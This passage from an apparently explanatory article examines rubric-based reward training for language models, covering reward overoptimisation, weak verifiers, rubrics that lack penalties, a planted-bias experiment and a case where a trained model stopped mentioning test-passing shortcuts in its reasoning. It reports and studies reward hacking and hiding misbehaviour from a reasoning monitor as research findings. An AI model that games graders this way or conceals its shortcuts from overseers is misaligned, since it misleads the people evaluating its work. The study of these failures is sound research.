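In the second request, "without hedging" can be read as a preference about style or as a presupposition that the evidence is certain. If it is only a preference for an answer without vague qualifications, "These documents don't support any percentage" satisfies it. Claude Sonnet's rubric included points for avoiding hedging, but under the note to the grader, a response that refused to give a number could not earn them, however plainly it refused.

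The same distinction applies to rubrics built from social values. A user can reasonably ask for kindness, but confirming that a dangerous dose is safe isn't kind.

Some requests are harder to divide. A user who writes "Suppose gravity were half as strong" is assuming something false on purpose, so correcting it would be unhelpful. "Help me explain why my brother was selfish" combines a moral judgment with events that only the user witnessed. A rubric's author can't check those events, but can require that the answer add no new accusations.

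Testing every presupposition would also be tedious. If someone asks for a birthday poem and gets the year of a famous song slightly wrong, the mistake may not be worth correcting. A sensible rule is to test a presupposition when the best answer would change if it were false. The bicarbonate dose easily meets that standard, because the patient may need monitoring or treatment.

A generator needs evidence to apply the rule. The generators in *ImpossibleRubrics* were given the relevant documents, while a generator that sees only the user's request has to rely on what it learned in training. Even with the documents, the generators did best when the evidence directly contradicted the user and much worse when it didn't address the point. A developer with limited time for expert review should therefore start with requests for a definite answer that the evidence may not provide.

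## What does training on a rubric gain over training on a single score?

A flawed rubric may still be worth training on if the alternatives are worse. One alternative is a reward model, still the standard way to train on human preferences according to Jia and colleagues. The usual version assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

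Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices, so the scores also reflect those people's biases.

The other alternative is a model judge that gives each answer one overall rating, which requires only a prompt.

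Most rubric training merges the marks for separate qualities into one number, so its gain over training on a single score depends on whether the rubric produces a better number. This makes it too strong to claim, as Chen and colleagues do, that single scores are "structurally inadequate" for training because they merge separate qualities while rubrics keep feedback on each.

### When more training makes answers worse

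Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how Goodhart's law affects reward models. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

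Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy using reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation.

Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

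reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. α reflects the early gain, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the answers are no better than at the start. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

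Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If half the variation in proxy scores were bell-shaped noise, each extra proxy point would still add half a gold point on average. Quality would improve more slowly than the proxy score, but it wouldn't decline.

Larger proxies and more data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy acted much like stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from the original.

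*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, and correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain achievable from preference data grows roughly with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 1,000 to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

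Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao's design with model judges that rated answers from 0 to 9. When the judges gave ratings without reasoning first, the policies' scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in Gao's study. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept scoring well, but they did so by learning to deceive the gold judge.

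*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and decline for policies trained on rubric rewards when the test questions differ from the training questions.

### The rubric or the reference answer?

The best-known case for rubric training comes from Gunjal and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on overall ratings, their best method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise accuracy from 35% to about 37.5%.

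The best method was the holistic one, in which the judge gave a single rating based on the whole rubric. It did better overall than adding up separate verdicts, so the gain seems to come from telling the judge what to look for rather than from splitting its judgment into separate verdicts.

The comparison with plain ratings also favored the rubric, because a stronger model had written each rubric from a reference answer that the judge giving plain ratings never saw. When Gunjal and colleagues showed that judge the reference answer, the rubric's lead became small. Another experiment, which trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

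| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer helped about as much as the reference answer alone. Training with rubrics written by Qwen-7B, a model about as small as the policy, led to a score of 31.9%, so the gain didn't come only from the knowledge of a stronger model.

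One possible explanation for the gain on HealthBench is that training on any checklist teaches a model to cover more points, which HealthBench rewards because it also uses rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final test, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes could have gained from them in both. GPQA-Diamond avoids these problems because it has fixed correct answers, and scores there did improve, but by much less.

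### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods more directly. The researchers took instructions from real conversations and had a 72-billion-parameter model read answers of varying quality to each one, then write a checklist for it. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The large model scored both against the checklist, with help from small programs where code could check a requirement, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

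They repeated the procedure with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same large model giving overall ratings without a checklist. Higher scores in the table are better. The first two benchmarks test whether answers meet detailed requirements, and the other two compare different answers to more general requests.

| Training signal | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
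|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Overall rating | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only training signal that improved every benchmark score, but the paper's title overstates the result. Training with the Skywork reward model gave slightly better results than checklists on Arena-Hard and much better results on AlpacaEval. Checklists had their clearest advantage on FollowBench, the benchmark most similar to the checklist training.

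The comparison with overall ratings is more convincing because the same large model gave both those ratings and the checklist scores. Training on checklists did better on all four benchmarks, including the two that don't grade answers against a list of requirements. Some of that advantage may come from the programs, or from the answers the large model was given while writing the checklists. On FollowBench, checklists written from the instruction alone raised the score only to 72.8.

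The reward models were much better than checklists at a different task, picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. On its safety questions, for instance, Skywork was right 93.0% of the time and the checklists 71.4%. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Training keeps producing new answers, and it makes some mistakes matter far more than others.

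### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain which mistakes those are. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β means stronger training. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, training favours an answer with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0.5 by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The policy soon stops producing answers with low rewards, so the mistakes that matter are increasingly those about answers with high rewards.

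The table applies Zhang and colleagues' formula to three imaginary rewards. Each figure is the average true quality of the trained policy's answers, as a percentile of the original policy's answers.

| Strength of training (1 ÷ β) | Correct ranking | Worse half in reverse order | Better half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| 4 | 77 | 75 | 63 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
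| 50 | 98 | 98 | 52 |

Reversing the worse half of the answers does almost no harm, while reversing the better half reproduces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. But the theory assumes that an answer's reward depends only on its true quality, which isn't the case for a reward that favours long answers regardless of quality.

Rubrics are weak at separating the best answers, which often tie because they meet all the same criteria. In one example, two answers correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind a girl's eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 compared them and revised the rubric, adding a criterion that the answer call for urgent imaging. Only one answer did, and the new scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

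Repeating this with four pairs of excellent answers from a range of leading models made the rubrics more accurate. On pairs of strong answers, their agreement with GPT-4.1's choices rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, which is still less than half. Ties counted as errors, so these figures don't mean the rubrics did worse than a coin toss.

Training on the refined rubrics also produced better policies. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's medical answers to those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, along with HealthBench scores.

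| Training signal | Preferred to Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Reward model, also trained on a stronger model's answers | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined rubric | 34.4% | 35.1% |

A rubric written from the question alone did worse than the reward models, so a rubric isn't automatically the better signal. Refinement also didn't eliminate overoptimisation. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training.

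The reward models were also at a disadvantage. They had 8 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that others have used up to 20 million examples. The refined rubrics drew on answers from 16 leading models, and GPT-4.1 mini checked each criterion.

### How fair are the comparisons?

A fair test would train one model on a rubric and another on a single score, using the same judge, background information and amount of training. People or models that had no part in the training would then assess both models' answers without seeing the rubric.

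Using the same judge matters because *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that final scores varied substantially when only the judge in rubric training changed. When rubrics appear to beat a reward model, the advantage may therefore come from the model that applied the rubric. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 compared the final answers without a rubric. This held both methods to the same standard, but GPT-4.1 was not an independent judge because it had also written the rubrics and labelled the reward models' training data.

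*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) meets more of these conditions. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, keeping the criteria, judge and number of steps the same across training runs and changing only how the judge's assessment was converted into a reward. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results on two measures. "Coverage" is the usual HealthBench score, and "appropriateness" uses separate criteria written by doctors and kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

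| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate verdicts, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One overall score, with the criteria in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the overall score did better on both measures, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' results. But both kinds of training made the answers much less appropriate than the original model's, even as the usual score improved. Measuring only coverage would have missed this decline.

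Two judges who saw no rubric also compared the original model with the one trained on added-up verdicts. In medicine, both preferred the original, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so judging without a rubric doesn't guarantee a clear answer. More importantly, every trained model in the study had learned from criteria, so the results can't show whether criteria are better than an overall rating given without them.

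Other experiments from 2026 leave similar gaps. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) changed only the reward and used two judges that were not given the training rubric. The expert-guided rubric did best, but it was compared with sparse rewards and rewards for finding the right documents, not with overall ratings. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) did compare an overall rating, a rubric and a list of errors, using the same judge for all three, on images of people trying on clothes. The list of errors beat the rubric on every measure with half as many calls to the judge. But the rubrics had no ideal image to draw on, and rubrics tend to be weakest without one.

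Liu, Yu and colleagues gave their non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge. Policies trained with these judges still performed poorly by the gold judge's standard. This is evidence that criteria alone don't prevent overoptimisation, although these small judges may have been unable to apply them well.

Checklists did better than overall ratings in Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison, which remains the closest to a fair test for a fixed amount of training. None of these studies makes the same comparison at several stages of reinforcement learning with independent assessors who don't see the criteria.

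Developers can also combine a rubric with a single score. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) averaged a rubric score with an independent overall score and, where possible, the results of automatic checks. They reduced the weight of the overall score as training went on. Four models improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. The researchers argue that an overall score can catch problems that separate criteria miss in how the parts of an answer fit together.

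Testing at several stages matters because the better reward can change as training continues. Suppose two rewards follow Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for the first and α = 0.8 and β = 0.1 for the second. At a distance of 1, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.70. At a distance of 3, the first still scores 0.75, but the second scores 1.50. Researchers who tested only at a distance of 1 would recommend the first reward, even though it does half as well as the second at a distance of 3.

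## How do models learn to score well without answering better?

Gao and colleagues' curves show that quality can fall while the reward keeps rising, but they don't show what the policy has learned to do. Rubrics make this easier to study because researchers can check each credited criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues did this on medical and science questions and found that the undeserved reward came partly from verifiers that misapplied the rubric and partly from rubrics that left out important qualities.

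### A weak verifier and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini is the weaker verifier but much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use verifiers like it.

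A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the policies' answers against the same rubrics but did not influence the training. The researchers first compared the verifiers' verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the untrained policy's answers. The table shows the results as percentages of all verdicts.

| Verifier and subject | Agrees with panel | Passes what the panel fails | Fails what the panel passes |
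|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

False passes are more dangerous in training than false fails, which deny the policy points it deserved. When a verifier wrongly passes a criterion, the policy earns points for an answer that doesn't meet it, and training makes such answers more common. Another candidate verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly passed 37.1% of medical criteria, and the researchers didn't train with it.

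The panel is only a stand-in for experts, so the researchers compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They used a score out of 100 that weights accuracy on passes and on fails equally. The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by the experts' standard it was about as accurate as the panel checking it. When the panel rejects something GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel may be wrong.

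GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about four to six points behind GPT-OSS-120B, but the two verifiers produced very different policies.

### How much of the new credit is undeserved?

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each policy on 300 questions it hadn't trained on. They looked at the criteria that the verifier credited this time but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

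exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria from the bicarbonate rubric: recommending about 150 mEq (5 points), explaining why only a partial correction comes first (4 points) and showing the calculation (3 points). If all three panel judges find no explanation of the partial correction in the answer, the exploitation rate is 4/12 = 33%. If even one judge accepts the explanation, the rate is zero. The measure is cautious because it requires the judges to reject a criterion unanimously.

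| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the new credit it gave was undeserved in both subjects. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's scores were at or near their highest when training ended, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no reason to stop.

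HealthBench scores, judged by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend, because random grading errors also produce undeserved new credit. For example, a policy that never changes might always meet the same 30 of 100 criteria, which the verifier always credits. If the verifier also wrongly credits a random 5% of the other 70 at each check, every newly credited criterion is a mistake. The exploitation rate is then 100%, even though the policy has learned nothing. The flat rates under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore be mostly random grading error, so they don't establish Mahmoud and colleagues' interpretation that a stronger verifier reduces reward hacking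 but doesn't eliminate it.

The rise under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of hacking. If real improvement had stopped and only random errors were left, GPT-4o-mini's average score wouldn't have kept rising while the panel's stood still. The policy must have been moving towards answers that GPT-4o-mini overrated.

The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. But the pattern appeared in both subjects, and again when they repeated the medical training with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies earned higher scores from the panel but were no less likely to exploit the weak verifier. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

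### Three mistakes that a policy can exploit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier marked a criterion as met but the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table illustrates the three main types with the bicarbonate rubric.

| Mistake | Criterion | What the answer contains | Share of cases |
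|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | The dose, but no time period | 36.0% |
| Treating unstated content as stated | Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Advice to correct partially, but no reason | 34.6% |
| Matching the topic too loosely | Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | A general paragraph about acidosis | 29.4% |

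In each example, the answer comes close enough that a hurried human marker might pass it too, but it leaves out something important for the doctor. A doctor who isn't told the time period could give the dose in ten minutes, and one who doesn't know why the first dose is small may increase it.

All three mistakes reward breadth over precision. If a verifier accepts half of a two-part requirement, a policy can score higher by mentioning many topics than by covering a few properly.

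The grading prompt already told the verifiers to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Their most common specific mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was still to accept an answer that met only one of two required conditions, so repeating the instruction more firmly is unlikely to be enough. The prompt also covered all the criteria in one call, which can make a judge lean towards "yes". That probably wasn't the main cause, since marking each medical criterion in a separate call changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

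GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the types reflect general limits of rubric marking rather than one model's weaknesses. Part of the similarity may come from the method, since the same two models described and sorted every case.

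### When the rubric leaves out the faults

In the first section's example, Answer B met both presence criteria but lost to Answer A, which skipped the calculation, because B also claimed that a rapid full correction is harmless. If the rubric lacked the 4-point criterion against that claim, B would win even with a verifier that made no mistakes.

| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
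| Without the penalty | 5/8 = 0.63 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

The ranking reverses, and the answer with the dangerous sentence now gets full marks. Without the penalty, a group of four answers like A and four like B has an average score of 0.81. Training would make answers like B more likely and answers like A less likely, even though every verdict was correct.

Keeping the penalty protects against only the error it describes. If Answer B had made a different false claim, such as that the patient needed no further blood tests, it would have scored 1.00 even with the penalty. A rubric's author can list most of what a good answer should contain, but there are far too many possible errors to list.

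To see whether real rubrics have this gap, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how often the policy met each kind of criterion before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
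|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

After training, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, probably because they are easy to add; "Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" fits almost any medical answer. Among the criteria about facts, the policy improved least on specific statements, which require some knowledge about the question.

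### Same judges, opposite verdicts

The three panel models then compared the original model to the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on those 500 questions. When they could see the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Excluding ties, they favored the trained policy with the rubric but the original without it on 70% of questions.

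The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, as the multitask model would predict when the reward mostly covers completeness. The share of disclaimer criteria that the policy met had more than doubled, but the judges rated its answers slightly less safe.

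These judges also had criteria, however. Their prompt required them to rate five defined qualities, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The last instruction comes close to prescribing the result. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. If a tenth of the claims are wrong in both a 10-claim answer and a 30-claim answer, the shorter one gets a 5 and the longer one a 3, even though their claims are equally reliable.

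No doctor compared the answers, so nobody knows how large the decline would look to an expert. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some independent evidence that there was a decline, because training also made medical answers worse in that study, judged by criteria that doctors had written.

Quality fell less with a stronger verifier. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The verifier's mistakes therefore seem to have done more harm in these runs than the gaps in the rubrics. But the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons even in the best case, which was science with the stronger verifier.

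### Why the answers grew longer

During training, the policy received only the question and then the reward, not the rubric. Because it couldn't read each question's criteria, it had to learn habits that earn high rewards across thousands of different rubrics.

In another test, the original model scored 0.75 on the medical questions by the panel's strict standard with the rubric in its prompt, and 0.25 without it. The policies trained with GPT-4o-mini never came close to 0.75 when they had only the question. A policy that can't see the rubric can still mention more things, some of which will be on it.

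During the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training and found that longer answers met more presence criteria, with a correlation of .53. Length had almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria.

Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more incorrect claims (a correlation of .20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−.01). The extra errors seem to come from making more claims, not from each claim being less reliable. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false statements and has to search through more text to find the advice that matters.

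This evidence is only correlational. Answer length, scores on presence criteria and errors all rose during the same training, and no run changed only the balance between presence and absence criteria. A direct test would train one policy on the full rubrics and another on the same rubrics with more weight on the absence criteria. If the shortage of penalties is the cause, the second policy should write shorter answers with fewer errors.

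The researchers offer results on HealthBench questions as further support. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria, and there the same policy's overall rubric-free rating fell less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The judges with and without the rubric disagreed in the same direction on 33% of questions instead of 70%. A more balanced rubric could explain why the judges disagreed less, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges didn't see them. A better explanation may be that the policy's answers grew less on these questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

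### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge may have many biases at once, and nobody knows when the policy starts to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) gets around this with CHERRL, a training set-up in which the researchers plant a known bias:

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the feature is self-praise, an answer that ends with "This response fully meets your needs" gains as much as it would from meeting half the rubric. The researchers record the rubric score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus instead of improving its answers. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed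 from the rubric judge's by 0.095 on average.

They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, in eight runs. Each run gave the bonus for one of four features, on either health questions from HealthBench or general instructions from VerInstruct. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the onset to the step at which the training reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The last column, explained below, compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers early in training.

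| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or polite closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words, such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
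| Instructions | Warm or polite closing | None | Not reported |
| Health | Fixed format | None | Not reported |

The onset depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. The choice hardly matters for most runs, but the three-part format spread so gradually that its onset could reasonably be placed anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

The hacked policies ended up worse at the tasks they had trained on than a policy trained without the bonus. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training on the rubric score alone raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The other two hacked health policies kept a small part of the improvement, scoring 43.2 and 44.4. The damage did not always show up on tests of general ability. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned to praise itself while training on instruction following scored 10.5, slightly above the original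 model's 10.3, although its score on an instruction-following test had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

### What makes a bias easy to find and easy to exploit

A policy can learn to use a bias only after it has happened to produce the feature and earned the bonus. The researchers suggest that this happens sooner when the feature already tends to appear in good answers, because training then rewards the two together. They measured the connection over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, with an odds ratio:

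odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Suppose 10% of successful answers contain self-praise, or odds of 10 to 90, and 17% of unsuccessful ones do, or odds of 17 to 83. The odds ratio is 0.11 ÷ 0.20, or about 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in both groups. Here it would be more common in unsuccessful answers, so a policy learning to answer well would at first use it less.

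Within each kind of task, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. But there were only six runs, and the pattern depends on how the researchers measured it. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the odds ratio was 1.01 for the three-part format and 0.78 for the words in health answers, yet the policy exploited the words 210 steps earlier. Those two features belong to different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. How often a feature appears initially may matter as much as its odds ratio. The researchers suggest that the two runs without hacking had none because the feature was rare, since a warm closing is unusual in a reply to a technical instruction.

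For the words in health answers, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset from step 133 to step 70. A small bias in a real judge might therefore go unnoticed in a short training run and cause trouble in a longer one.

Once the policy has found a bias, how quickly it exploits that bias seems to depend on how easily it can produce the rewarded feature. When the researchers asked the original Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the words every time, the warm tone 98.7% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time, and the three-part format only 66% of the time. In the health run that rewarded certain words, the share of answers containing them rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The share of answers using the three-part format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up.

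If this holds more widely, a stronger policy would exploit some biases faster, because it can produce difficult patterns on request. The experiment used only one small policy, so it can't test that. The planted bonus, worth half the rubric, is also larger and simpler than most biases in real judges, so CHERRL is better evidence of how hacking develops than of how often it happens.

### Hiding the fault instead of avoiding it

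Absence criteria are scarce, but whether adding more penalties would solve the problem depends on whether they apply to the fault itself or only to a visible sign of it. An accident at Google shows what can go wrong when a penalty applies only to the sign. It didn't involve a rubric, so it is an analogy and not direct evidence about rubric training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A model that writes "I'll just make the test pass without fixing the bug" can avoid such a penalty by either fixing the bug or leaving out that sentence.

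Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

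Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process couldn't see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. However, the run was small, and Google didn't release the model.

The model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took, so the model hadn't learned to conceal them reliably. Any concealment also need not have been intentional. If reasoning that mentions a shortcut gets less reward than reasoning that doesn't, training makes such mentions rarer, whether or not the model stops using the shortcut.

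The same could happen with an absence criterion in a rubric. Suppose it penalises answers that "express unjustified certainty", and the verifier looks for words such as "definitely". A policy can avoid the penalty by writing "780 mEq is generally considered appropriate", which sounds more careful but recommends the same dangerous dose. A criterion that penalises recommending more than about 150 mEq in the first four hours is harder to evade, because the policy has to change the dose.

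## What makes a rubric harder to game?

A criterion about the dose itself is hard to evade, but a training rubric may have 30 criteria, and a policy can gain from the weakest ones. Some are so general that one habit satisfies them on every question. The verifier misapplies others, and the most important criterion may be missing. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these failures and ways to detect when those remedies fail.

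### Criteria that become predictable

Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet that criterion on thousands of questions, whatever else the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* tries to reward such habits less reliably by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and scoring the answers on the rest, always keeping at least three.

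Software that drops criteria from a rubric must drop the same ones for every answer to a question, because training compares those answers with each other. Suppose two identical answers recommend 150 mEq and omit the calculation. If the software scored one only on the dose and the other only on the calculation, they would get 1 and 0, and training would treat the first as better. Scoring both on the same criteria always gives them equal scores.

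On average, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion. What differs is how much the lead varies from step to step:
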